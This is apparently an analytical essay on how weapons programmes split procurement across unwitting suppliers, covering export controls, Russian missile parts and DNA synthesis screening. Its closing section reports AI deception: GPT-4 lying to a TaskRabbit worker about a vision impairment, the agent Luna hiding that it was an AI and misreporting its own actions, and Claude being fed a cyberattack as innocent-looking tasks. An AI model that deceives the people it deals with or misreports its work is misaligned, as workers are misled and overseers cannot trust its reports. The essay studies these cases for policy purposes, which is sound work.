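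In November 2004 the International Atomic Energy Agency created the Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit to bring together everything it knew about procurement networks. The unit also keeps old information accessible so analysts can connect a new enquiry with an earlier one, which British officials failed to do with the supergun tubes in 1988.

Two years later the agency began asking governments and companies for more information. By the end of 2007 it had approached some 20 states, and several were passing on export denials, as well as enquiries that their companies had received but not filled. Such enquiries are especially valuable because they may leave no other official record. Karni's first enquiry about the spark gaps, for example, led to no licence application, refusal or shipment.

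States give this information voluntarily, and the agency has agreed to keep it highly confidential. Its staff once proposed that the governing board ask every member state to volunteer information on denials, enquiries and certain exports. The committee that considered the idea could not agree on any recommendations.

Tarvainen does not name any network that the outreach programme uncovered, perhaps because of confidentiality. The agency's best public success in combining records came after the 1991 war, when it reconstructed Iraq's purchases, but in that case it had the Security Council's backing and already knew who the buyer was.

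### From a UN panel to a group of governments

The Security Council appoints panels of experts to investigate breaches of its sanctions. A panel gathers information from governments and its own enquiries and reports to the Council, which has to renew the panel's mandate. Any permanent member can veto the renewal, as Russia did for the panel on North Korea in March 2024.

Eleven governments then set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). They did so in October 2024, according to their statement in Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026). The members include the United States, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia. They contribute their own information, and the team combines it with open sources and publishes the results.

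MSMT's latest report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), is about workers rather than parts. North Korea sends them abroad and uses some of their earnings to pay for its weapons programmes. According to the report, Russia disguises North Korean workers as students by giving them student visas. Other North Koreans make military drones in Russian factories. A visa record alone would identify the holder only as a student, so somebody would have to compare it with information about where that person works.

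The team estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries. The wide range is not surprising, since most of the workers are in China and Russia.

North Korea has called the team a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). The team does lack a Security Council mandate, and its members were hardly neutral about North Korea to begin with. But Russia cannot close it down with a veto, and the team gave 35 countries advance notice of its findings so that they could reply.

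Governments have also used the team's work. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) describes an October statement in which 11 countries and the European Union highlighted the team's findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions.

It is less clear how much was lost with the UN panel. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) covers a report by a Seoul human rights group, which found that sanctioned coal and mineral exports had recovered without UN oversight. The group also describes a shipping network that runs through China and Russia. The two countries' tolerance of the trade may matter more than the loss of the panel.

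### Customs and company records

Customs services hold far more records than any of these bodies does. A declaration may contain a tariff code, a description, the quantity, value and date, the ports or countries, and the names of the parties, according to *Understanding nuclear trade* by Versino, Cojazzi and Contini. Some countries release records of individual shipments, which private companies sell to subscribers. Others publish only totals for each product and month. In the EU and several other places, statisticians must keep confidential any figures that would identify a single trader or shipment.

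Analysts can learn something even from trade totals by comparing the exporting country's records with the importing country's. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov studied exports from the EU and Britain to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. About half of the exports they considered abnormal in 2022 and 2023 never appeared in the import records of the stated destination. Goods in product groups under EU sanctions were 30 to 50 percent more likely to be missing from those records.

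Officials can use results like this to decide which routes to watch, but not which firms. The same is true of Scheckenhofer's (2025) finding that three countries friendly to Russia were 8 percentage points more likely than neutral countries to re-export military goods there after the war began.

Versino and colleagues show that price can sometimes separate controlled goods from ordinary ones under the same tariff code. One controlled type of pressure gauge costs more than ordinary gauges but less than the most sophisticated ones. Filtering a country's monthly imports by average price left a much smaller set of trades for analysts to ask about. The filter works best on small quantities, since an average over many items can hide an unusual purchase.

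Analysts need names to find a particular buyer. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes work by the research group C4ADS on Pakistan's nuclear purchasing. The analysts started with 55 Pakistani buyers that the American and Japanese governments had already identified. They looked up the foreign companies that supplied these buyers, and then everyone else in Pakistan who bought from the same suppliers. This produced 3,080 new names, which they ranked by risk. While they were working, the US Commerce Department added to its Entity List at least six of the companies they had rated particularly high risk.

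When a new front company buys from the same specialised supplier as an earlier one, the shared supplier can link the two even though their names differ. This doesn't help much when the supplier sells ordinary bearings to many factories, or when the weapons programme finds a new supplier for each new front.

Company registers can add the names of owners and directors, if the registers are public and accurate. A missing entry can also be informative. In another case the researchers found a firm about half an hour from an enrichment plant that had imported lathes, ball bearings, valves, heat exchangers and measuring devices. They could find no trace of its business online or in corporate registries. The combination is much more interesting than any single item, but the trade records were too vague to show whether any of the goods were controlled, and nobody has publicly confirmed what the firm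 was doing.

### How well the methods have worked

Arterburn and colleagues also tested whether machine learning could do some of this work. One of their models is meant to identify buyers already on a list when their names are spelled differently, using details such as the address and trading partners. It flagged 46 of 6,179 new shipments. Analysts checked the flags in about an hour and found two false alarms. The model also found several shipments that manual screening had missed, but the researchers say it is poor at finding new companies.

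Another model, an autoencoder, is meant for new ones. It learns to compress and rebuild records of ordinary trade. Analysts recognise unusual shipments because the model rebuilds them badly. It searched 4.3 million records and produced 50 leads, including the firm near the enrichment plant. The Commerce Department later added at least four of the companies to the Entity List.

Four out of 50 is encouraging for a search that began with millions of records, but it is not quite a success rate. The other leads may include front companies that nobody has exposed yet, and a place on the Entity List is an official judgement rather than proof. The study also does not give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many front companies were in the data. The "ordinary" trade used to train the model probably included some, since the researchers could remove only companies already under suspicion.

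Commercial screening of goods gives more false alarms. IHS Markit (2021), a data company, ran its own product on 100,000 real descriptions from shipping documents. The product flagged 3,408 as dual-use or military goods, and 2,266 of those flags were wrong. The company reports a false-positive rate of 2.3 percent, which is correct as a share of all the descriptions, but an official checking the flags would find two out of three wrong. A simple keyword search did better than machine learning, with 58 percent of its flags wrong compared with 72 percent. Even a correct flag showed only that the goods were dual-use or military, and such goods also have legal buyers.

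Much better figures exist for other kinds of fraud. Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data*, used prices and volumes to find trade in which cheap plastic scrap was probably traded under the codes for more valuable goods. The model had a precision of 0.89 (89 percent of its flags were correct) and a recall of 0.92 (it found 92 percent of the cases it was supposed to find).

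That precision would not carry over to weapons programmes, which are much rarer. Suppose a model also found 92 percent of the 100 programmes among the million buyers and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the civil buyers. It would produce 92 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones.

A model for detecting controlled exports can be highly accurate yet useless, because such exports are rare. Nelson's *Machine learning for detection of trade in strategic goods* reports that only 2.7 percent of American exports by value went out under a government licence in 2018. A model that labelled every export as ordinary would therefore be right about 97 percent of the trade without detecting any controlled goods. Nelson proposes training a separate model for each controlled item, using past shipments that exporters declared as controlled, along with uncontrolled shipments under the same tariff codes.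 Officials could then look for unlicensed shipments that resemble the controlled ones.

Nelson has not tested the idea on real data. It seems most promising for finding exporters who did not realise they needed a licence. A smuggler's false declaration may look nothing like the honest ones in the training data, and an unlisted part has no control-list number to learn from.

### Why the records stay apart

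Companies are reasonably reluctant to reveal their customers and prices, because competitors could use that information. But analysts would need only the buyer's name, the item and the date, not the price, to notice that several firms had received enquiries from the same buyer. A central office could also warn a firm about a customer without telling it which other firms the customer had approached. The office would still have to be trustworthy, because even a list of enquiries reveals something about a firm's business.

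Secret intelligence is harder to share. FFI (2007), the Norwegian defence research institute, found that states had not cooperated as well as they could have in investigating the Khan network, possibly because some wanted to protect their sources and methods. Public records partly avoid this problem, since an analyst can report a suspicious shipment found in a commercial database without exposing an informant. But governments can cut off access to these records too. Björtvedt and Perrotta Berlin (2026), who measure how goods get around the sanctions on Russia, have no Russian customs data from May 2024 onwards. They can still use the trade figures of Russia's partners, but those are less detailed than records of individual shipments.

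Information also tends to flow in one direction. Fitzpatrick reports that some governments were reluctant to let the IAEA approach their companies because the agency would not, for confidentiality reasons, pass back damaging information that could help them decide on licences. Sharing more might lead some states to stop contributing, but others see little point in contributing if they get nothing back. Fitzpatrick suggested that the agency coordinate with governments that run their own industry programmes. Firms already have reasons to keep quiet about a customer, and they have another if they hear nothing back after making a report.

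A system for sharing information in both directions helps only if officials use it. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) concludes that member states do not use the European Commission's systems for exchanging information uniformly or to their full potential.

False alarms waste honest firms' time and sometimes lose them orders. They also take up the time of analysts who might otherwise have found a real programme. The usual reply is that a flag should lead to a question rather than a refusal. An analyst can look up a company in a register within minutes, ask the exporter about the order if something seems odd, and request a visit only if the answers are poor.

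Whether that is enough depends on the number of flags. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal year 2025, so an agency of that size could visit all 248 buyers who matched on five parts in the worked example and have most of the year left. It could not visit all 4,600 who matched on at least four within a year. If the civil buyers were engineering firms that wanted all the same things, the agency would have 118,000 names, and even looking them up in the register would take years.

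## Have the controls stopped divided procurement?

Iraq, Pakistan and Libya all received a good part of what they ordered, so export controls have not stopped divided procurement altogether. The controls may still have been worth having, because they can prevent a government from getting a weapon, delay the weapon, make it more expensive, or expose the programme to other governments.

Prevention is harder to show than delay or higher cost. Somebody would have to find a government that tried to buy the parts and gave up because it couldn't get them, rather than because it lost a war or changed its policy. To measure delay, analysts have to guess how long the programme would have taken if its agents could have ordered freely. Higher cost is easier to show, since investigators can compare what a front company paid with the normal price. Pakistan's agents, for example, sometimes paid 50 per cent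 more.

Exposure leaves the clearest evidence, because officials can often say which enquiry or shipment revealed a programme. But exposure only helps if somebody acts on it, and officials can draw the wrong conclusion. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American government presented an Iraqi order for aluminium tubes as evidence of a centrifuge programme. Montgomery notes that the tubes were for rocket motors.

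### Kemp's argument

Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and former science adviser at the US State Department, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly every state can now build a basic gas centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover.

The wartime uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee employed some 12,000 people at its peak. By the 1960s a few dozen people could build a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. The machine tools it requires were advanced in the 1950s but are now ordinary, and a plant that small is hard to detect. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, and that there was now "really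 no way to stop" countries from making suitable centrifuges.

The historical evidence comes from 21 centrifuge programmes. According to Jenkins's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment plants did so without outside help. If Kemp is right, a government that cannot buy parts for a good centrifuge can make a worse one at home, and will place few orders for anyone to connect.

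Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. According to Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, Kemp accepts that they make the work harder and can keep a state from building high-performance machines. Kemp would put more effort into addressing the reasons governments want nuclear weapons, by reducing the threats they face and making the pursuit of a bomb shameful rather than prestigious.

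### The case for delay and exposure

A year earlier, Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013) had argued nearly the opposite in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*. They wrote that almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that had sought or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years depended heavily on foreign supplies, and that purely home-made centrifuges were rare. They also doubted that a developing country would choose the simplest kind of centrifuge, which would take about as much commitment as a somewhat better one but produce less. The country would probably still have to buy abroad to build it in large numbers.

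They argue that a refused order harms a weapons programme even if the buyer later finds another seller, because the programme loses time and may have to accept poorer parts or change its design, which can cause new failures. Each enquiry also leaves a trace. One large European company that secret nuclear programmes often approached estimated that fewer than one in a thousand of its enquiries were suspicious. Even so, in late 2006 the export control office of a large European manufacturer recognised a pattern of enquiries that it suspected were for Pakistan's centrifuge programme. It could see the pattern because it collected enquiries from the firm's subsidiaries and sales agents around the world.

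The two sides disagree even about the facts of past programmes, such as Sweden's. According to MIT News, Kemp found that Sweden was among the countries that had developed centrifuge technology independently. Albright and colleagues write that Sweden worked on centrifuges from 1969 to 1979 with good people and plenty of money, but cancelled the programme without a functioning prototype.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Kemp's two-year average is the time needed to develop a simple centrifuge. Albright and colleagues estimate about ten years for a first plant of simple machines, starting without designs or experienced staff. A government could therefore develop a centrifuge in two years and need another eight to build a plant that could supply a bomb.

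An early American study partly supports both sides. National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a once-secret report by Union Carbide, a contractor to the commission. The company thought that a small secret plant would "not be too difficult" to build, even for a relatively underdeveloped country, but that building it quickly would require foreign help.

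### Five programmes

The controls did not stop Pakistan from getting the bomb, and they may not have caused much of the delay either. Albright and colleagues say that Pakistan needed about ten years to get an adequate plant, and that its first six groups of production centrifuges all failed within six months. Pakistan was using a difficult design that Khan had stolen. According to Montgomery, Khan's plans replaced an earlier Pakistani plan for a simpler machine. If Kemp's estimates are right, stricter controls in the mid-1970s might even have helped Pakistan by forcing it back to the simpler design.

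Iraq's case is harder to reconcile with Kemp's argument. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* reports that Iraq began its centrifuge programme in 1987 with an old, unclassified American design. By early 1988 it was having trouble making the parts and running test machines, and it turned to foreign firms. Iraq is an imperfect test of the argument, because the design was older than the one Kemp had in mind and Iraq gave it only about a year. But according to Albright, Iraq's managers also knew they could not make parts for a modern centrifuge accurately enough. Their dependence on foreign firms gave governments a chance to discover the programme, but governments mostly missed that chance until after the war.

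Libya never had a working plant, but the network's informants and the seizure of the BBC China did more to expose its order than licensing did. Kemp accepts that Libya's own institutions held it back, and told MIT News that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse. That is quite close to Albright's view. Opinions differ on how close Libya came to a bomb. Fitzpatrick said in 2007 that it might have had one by then if it had not given up its programme. That seems too high an estimate of a programme that could not assemble one of its newer centrifuges.

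Iran started its enrichment programme in 1985 and did not build its first plant until the early 2000s, even with Khan's designs. In 2002 and 2003 a European manufacturer received several enquiries for valves from trading companies in different countries, suspected they were for Iran's programme, and told the authorities. The authorities took more than a year to agree and warn others, and by then Iran had bought the valves elsewhere. Fitzpatrick quotes an Iranian official who was confident that "you can get anything you need from Dubai". The controls helped expose the programme, and Montgomery says knowledge of the centrifuge design later helped those who sabotaged it, including with the Stuxnet computer virus. Iran still learned to enrich uranium in quantity, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants.

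North Korea also revealed its centrifuge programme by ordering aluminium tubes with telltale dimensions. Montgomery thinks governments could have constrained the programme if they had handled this clue better. Instead, North Korea learned to make the parts itself, probably by 2009. This supports Kemp's point about home production, though North Korea was copying one of Pakistan's better designs rather than building the simplest machine. Even a complete ban on centrifuge parts would not have prevented its first nuclear test, in 2006, because that test used plutonium.

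### A slowdown with several explanations

Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, found that later nuclear weapons projects were slower than earlier ones. All seven serious projects that governments began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten begun later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and they took about seventeen years. This suggests that technology was not the main obstacle, since later projects should otherwise have been faster.

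Hymans does not think this slowdown is good evidence for export controls. It began in the 1970s, when inspections and export bans were still weak. Hymans instead blames political leaders who interfered with their scientists, as happened in Iraq, which spent about $1 billion and produced no highly enriched uranium.

The timing is a strong objection to giving controls all the credit. But the controls of the 1970s were weaker for parts than for whole plants, and France cancelled the plutonium plant it had promised Pakistan. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that fewer countries get what they need when suppliers act as a cartel, and that nuclear weapons could spread faster if competition between great powers makes it harder for suppliers to do so.

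Controls and bad management probably made each other's effects worse. A government that cannot buy a complete plant has to find hundreds of parts, get them through different countries and make them fit together. A badly run programme may lose a year over a missing shipment that a well-run one could cope with.

### Foreign parts in Russian weapons

Russia is a different test of the controls because it already has a large arms industry and needs a constant supply of parts rather than one plant. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many Western governments have openly tried to cut off that supply.

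Ukrainian military intelligence publishes a database of the foreign parts it has identified. On 30 September 2026, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons* listed 6,107 parts in 208 weapons, up from 5,816 parts in 202 weapons in August, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine uncovers thousands of Western-made parts hidden inside Russian missiles and drones*. The total also grows when Ukraine examines more wreckage, so the increase does not show that Russia bought more. The database can also list the same product more than once, as it does with a Texas Instruments microcontroller that has two entries with the same markings for one missile, the RM-48U.

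That missile has 114 entries from about 40 manufacturers. Many are ordinary diodes and logic chips. One chip from the American company Analog Devices has a production date of June 2022, four months after the invasion, so it cannot have come from a stockpile Russia built beforehand.

*US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in September that Russia was still using dozens of American and European components in its ballistic missiles. TechRadar's *Ukrainian intelligence exposes 35 firms* reports that Ukraine linked 63 of 140 components in the upgraded Iskander-1000 to 35 named firms.

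The factories depend on foreign equipment too. *Ukrainian intelligence says Russia’s missile makers use gear from seven countries* (Vivdych, 2026) covers 30 foreign-made items at Russian arms plants, 17 of them made outside China. Some of the Chinese machines contain European, Japanese and Taiwanese parts. A European firm that sells a part to a Chinese machine builder may not know that the machine will make missiles in Russia.

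The large American chipmakers say they stopped selling to Russia in 2022 and do not approve of anyone diverting their products there. This is probably true of their direct sales, but most of these parts pass through distributors. The Ukrainian database therefore includes a request that manufacturers trace the supply chain when their parts turn up in weapons, and that they write conditions into their contracts with distributors. Ukraine also records the serial numbers of parts from jet-powered drones, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026). With a serial number or production date, a manufacturer may be able to identify the distributor that received the part.

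Governments can then act against the middlemen. Militarnyi's *Ozon, Wildberries, Oil Refineries, and Banks* (2026) reports that the EU added 12 people and 101 entities, including suppliers, to its sanctions list in November 2026. A trader can set up another company, but the new company has to find new customers and a new bank.

The wreckage proves that the controls have not cut Russia off, but it is poor evidence of how many parts Russia gets or what it pays. Trade records are better evidence, and the exports that vanished on the way to Russia's neighbours suggest large-scale diversion. Price and quantity have to be considered together, because if Russia pays twice as much for the same number of chips, the controls work like a tax and it can still build the missiles.

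### Why ordinary chips are harder to control

If Russia built 1,000 missiles a year with 114 foreign parts in each, it would need 114,000 parts, few enough to fit in a van. The world's factories make roughly a trillion chips a year, so if all these parts were chips, Russia would need about one in every nine million chips made.

A maker of specialised vacuum valves has few customers and may know what most of them do, whereas a maker of logic chips sells through distributors to a huge number of firms it never meets. Because the same chip works in a washing machine and a missile, officials cannot set a useful technical threshold for controlling it. A catch-all clause covers the sale if the seller knows about the military use, but the distributor's clerk usually has no way of knowing. Checking every buyer could easily cost more than the goods. Having a product regularly signal its location may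 make sense for an expensive AI chip, but not for a diode.

TechRadar's headline on the Iskander-1000 calls stopping the illegal trade "nearly impossible". That is fair for diodes and basic logic chips. The missile's programmable AMD chip has fewer makers and is harder to replace, so the headline may be too pessimistic about it. Officials would probably do better to concentrate on such parts, because a missile missing one of its 140 components may be useless.

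### Priority lists and the re-export clause

The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan have drawn up a shared list of the goods Russia most needs for its weapons, based partly on what investigators found in those weapons. The list has 50 tariff codes, arranged in tiers, with some of the most important electronics at the top. Because it uses tariff codes instead of technical definitions, banks and customs officers can apply it from ordinary shipping papers. But tariff codes are broad, so the list also covers much harmless trade, and a dishonest exporter can declare a different code.

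Since March 2024 the EU has also required exporters of certain sensitive goods to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts. The rule covers sales to most countries outside the EU, with exceptions for partners such as the United States and Japan. The contract must include an adequate remedy if the buyer breaks the ban, and an exporter that learns of a breach must tell the authorities.

The clause gives an honest distributor a good reason to question its customers. But a front company can sign it, much as it would sign a false end-user certificate, and suing a company with no assets achieves little. The exporter also has a contract only with the first buyer, while a chip may change hands several times before it reaches Russia.

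It is difficult to credit either measure with a particular result because both arrived while governments were adding sanctions and Russia was finding new suppliers. A missile that lands in 2026 may also contain chips bought before the clause existed. A better test would compare trade in goods on the priority list with trade in similar unlisted goods, before and after the listing. Even then, a fall in listed trade might only mean that exporters had started using other customs codes.

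### The networks nobody has found

Court cases and seizures reveal only purchases that failed or were eventually discovered. Missile wreckage has the opposite bias, because it contains only parts that got through. Neither can provide a success rate. Albright, Brannan and Stricker acknowledge in *Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan* that "no one knows how many" nuclear procurement operations exist. Exposing ten networks would be an excellent record if there were twelve, but a poor one if there were a hundred.

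In Iraq and Libya, investigators have been able to check whether the controls worked by comparing the buyer's orders with what other governments had noticed at the time. But these are only two cases, and both programmes ended without a bomb.

The missing cases could also make controls look worse than they are. A government that decided against a weapons programme because the parts would be too hard to get may have left no record. Hymans's figures have a similar problem. A small project that failed early is easier to hide than a nuclear test, so the true failure rate may be higher than those figures suggest.

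The lack of recent public examples is only weak evidence against Kemp's theory. A state that made simple centrifuges at home would place few suspicious orders, so it would be among the least likely to be discovered.

### Who pays for the controls

Honest exporters pay for staff and checks, face delays, and lose some orders to competitors in countries with looser rules. When an order goes elsewhere, the exporter's government also loses a chance to learn about the buyer. Albright and colleagues wrote in 2013 that Chinese substitutes for some nuclear-related goods were often unreliable, but warned that they could improve within five to ten years. If they do, refusing an order will cost the exporter as much as before but do less to slow a weapons programme.

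Buyers in poorer countries can lose access to goods as well as money. A hospital in Kyrgyzstan may need an instrument whose tariff code is on the priority list. The foreign supplier knows that Russia gets goods through Kyrgyzstan, and may turn down a small sale because checking it is too much trouble. No government has refused a licence, so the lost sale does not appear in licensing statistics.

Suspicion can also fall on a whole region. Albright and colleagues' list of possible future suppliers of concern included India, Turkey, Brazil and all of Southeast Asia. The list may be a reasonable guide for analysts, but a careful Malaysian workshop can do little about a warning that covers its whole region.

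Developing countries have long complained that a small group of supplier governments decides what they may buy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to equipment for peaceful nuclear energy, but members outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group have no vote on the group's lists. Supplier governments reply that the treaty also forbids them to help other countries get nuclear weapons, and that they cannot comply without asking what their exports are for.

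Governments can reduce the burden by checking a regular civil buyer once and then letting it import approved goods without a new licence for each order. The United States has done this for some companies in China and India. The arrangement suits a large manufacturer with a compliance department better than a provincial hospital that buys one instrument every few years.

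## What carries over to plans divided among AI systems and people?

A person can split a harmful plan into requests that each look ordinary to an AI system, which then acts as an unwitting supplier. An AI system can also take the buyer's place and split a plan into jobs for people and firms who don't know what the whole is for. The first method has already been used in a serious attack, but the evidence on the second so far consists mostly of tests, experiments and odd jobs.

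### Requests that look ordinary

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, found that spies were using it to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. It gave Claude the work in pieces, as technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

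Claude's position was a little like that of SCOPE, the Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts from drawings it had to give back. But Anthropic could see far more than SCOPE's managers could, because it had records of all the requests to Claude. The sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection systems. At the busiest times, the group's software made several requests a second, which no human team could do.

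Investigators then spent ten days working out how far the operation went. They used Claude to go through the data, banned accounts as they found them, and warned the victims and the authorities. British trade officials in one department had also received both supergun enquiries, but had kept no proper record of the first.

This is Anthropic's own account of an operation that was large and fast enough to notice. A smaller or slower one might not have stood out. Anthropic also sees only the use of its own model, so it could not tell whether the group had given other pieces to another company's AI.

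The group also had trouble with its supplier. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Libya's suppliers had failed to make some centrifuge parts at all. But a bad part from a workshop could delay a buyer by months, while a bad answer from an AI delays the user by little more than the time it takes to ask again.

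### People who work for an AI

Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described the second case long before any AI could attempt it. In his scenario, an AI orders biological materials from laboratories over the internet and pays or deceives a person into combining them. Neither the laboratories nor the person understands the plan. The scenario assumes an AI with scientific abilities far beyond any human's, but it also assumes that laboratories will fill a stranger's order, which people can check today.

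The best-known early case of an AI hiring a person became public in March 2023 and involved OpenAI's GPT-4. ARC Evals, which ran the test, describes it in *The TaskRabbit example*. The testers gave the model a false name, a payment card and an account on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. They told it to hire someone to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. A researcher carried out the model's browsing commands by hand and, when the model got stuck, suggested asking the worker for more help.

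The worker opened the account, solved a puzzle and then jokingly asked whether the customer was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment. The worker solved a second puzzle, but it had expired by the time the model used the answer, and the researcher stopped there.

The advertisement explained what the service did, so the job itself was not secret. But the worker did not know who the customer was, asked a sensible question and got a false answer, much as an exporter might get a false end-user certificate. Unlike the worker, the testers could read the model's reasoning as it prepared the lie.

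Later AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision, have needed less help. In 2025, several spent 33 days trying to gather 100 people for a story reading. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* records that they made up a list of 93 email contacts, but that about 25 people came to the reading in a San Francisco park.

In 2026 an agent called Luna ran a shop in the same city for Andon Labs and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna did not tell some applicants that it was an AI when it judged that this would put them off. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database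 of AI incidents, reports that Luna also lied about what it had done in the shop and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

The website RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets agents advertise jobs and pay people through software. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 jobs publicly visible on 20 February. Posters had submitted 99 of them through channels meant for software. People may have submitted some of these themselves, and software may have posted some of the others through an ordinary browser. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that used the software channels, so workers could not reliably tell whether a person or software had posted a job.

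One set of jobs involved telephoning a public library with questions and sending the answers to a web address, where a program apparently collected them. Callers would know what to ask but not why. The purpose of other jobs was clearer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes an agent's request for someone to hand "my human David" a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona.

Mehta and Deshkumar also found plainly dubious jobs, such as opening email accounts in bulk or impersonating somebody in job interviews, which a worker could find suspicious without seeing the rest of the plan. The market was also still small. Workers had filled very few of the places on offer, and a reporter who tried the site earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). But the company has since described live uses in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, including data collection and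 a laundromat managed by an AI.

In British security tests reported in August 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI used fake identities to target real people (News Talk 1090 WKBZ-AM, *AI Agents Use Fake Identities In Security Test, Target Real People*, 2026). The models used deception, but none of these cases involves an AI dividing its own harmful plan among unwitting workers.

### Who would be guilty

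Krook asks what the law would do if an AI agent hired people for separate errands that together made up a crime. In English law, someone who unknowingly carries out part of a crime is called an innocent agent. In an old case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders, but not his wife, of murder.

Responsibility therefore passes to whoever organised the crime. But an AI organiser cannot be held responsible, because the law does not treat it as a person capable of guilt. The user may have asked only for something legal, and the developer may not have foreseen what the agent would do. Krook concludes that a crime could then occur for which nobody is responsible. Khan's network did not raise this problem, because people ran it and several of them ended up in court.

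A worker who suspects something and decides not to ask might still be guilty through wilful ignorance, a standard similar to the tests of suspicion in export law. Krook would go further and hold users and workers strictly liable, meaning without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. This seems reasonable for users, who can choose what their agents may do. It is harder on workers, who may not know they are working for an agent, and it might discourage them from reporting a job they have already finished.

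A simpler measure would be to require a named person or company behind every job. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an agent has no legal identity, so the contract must belong to its developer, the account owner or the platform. Andon Labs employs its staff itself, so it is clear who holds the contract. On RentAHuman, a worker who wants to sue for unpaid wages may first have to find out whom to sue.

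### Split orders for DNA

The trade in synthetic DNA has features of both the old problem and the new one. Researchers send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. Most orders are for ordinary research, but some sequences come from dangerous organisms. Customers can split an order among several providers, as Iraq did with centrifuge parts, so each provider sees only its own share.

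American rules on nucleic acid screening began in 2010 as voluntary guidance, which the government revised in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), published that April, carried out part of President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. As a condition of federal funding, life scientists were to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from companies that followed the framework.

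Those companies had to check both the customer and the sequence. They also had to report suspicious orders, keep records and protect their data, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary on an online forum. The aim was to keep dangerous material from people without a legitimate need for it.

The framework borrowed directly from export controls. A federal form on OMB.report defines the sequences of concern largely by two government lists, one of dangerous organisms and toxins and the other the Commerce Control List, which American exporters use. This definition can miss dangerous sequences that the lists don't cover. The government planned to widen it in October 2026 to cover other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, including those from unlisted organisms.

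Before then, on 5 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement was still not available in September 2026, according to the health department's page on the subject, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that the order called for ways to enforce the rules and for a strategy to cover work without federal funding. The order therefore did not reject screening, but it has led to a long period in which nobody can be sure what the next rules will require.

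The funding condition had a large gap because it did not bind buyers who used private money. In January, the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that American sellers of synthetic DNA had no legal duty to screen orders for hazardous sequences. It also reported that several companies would ship fragments of controlled viruses to home addresses without asking questions. A careful provider that turns a customer away may lose the sale to one of these companies.

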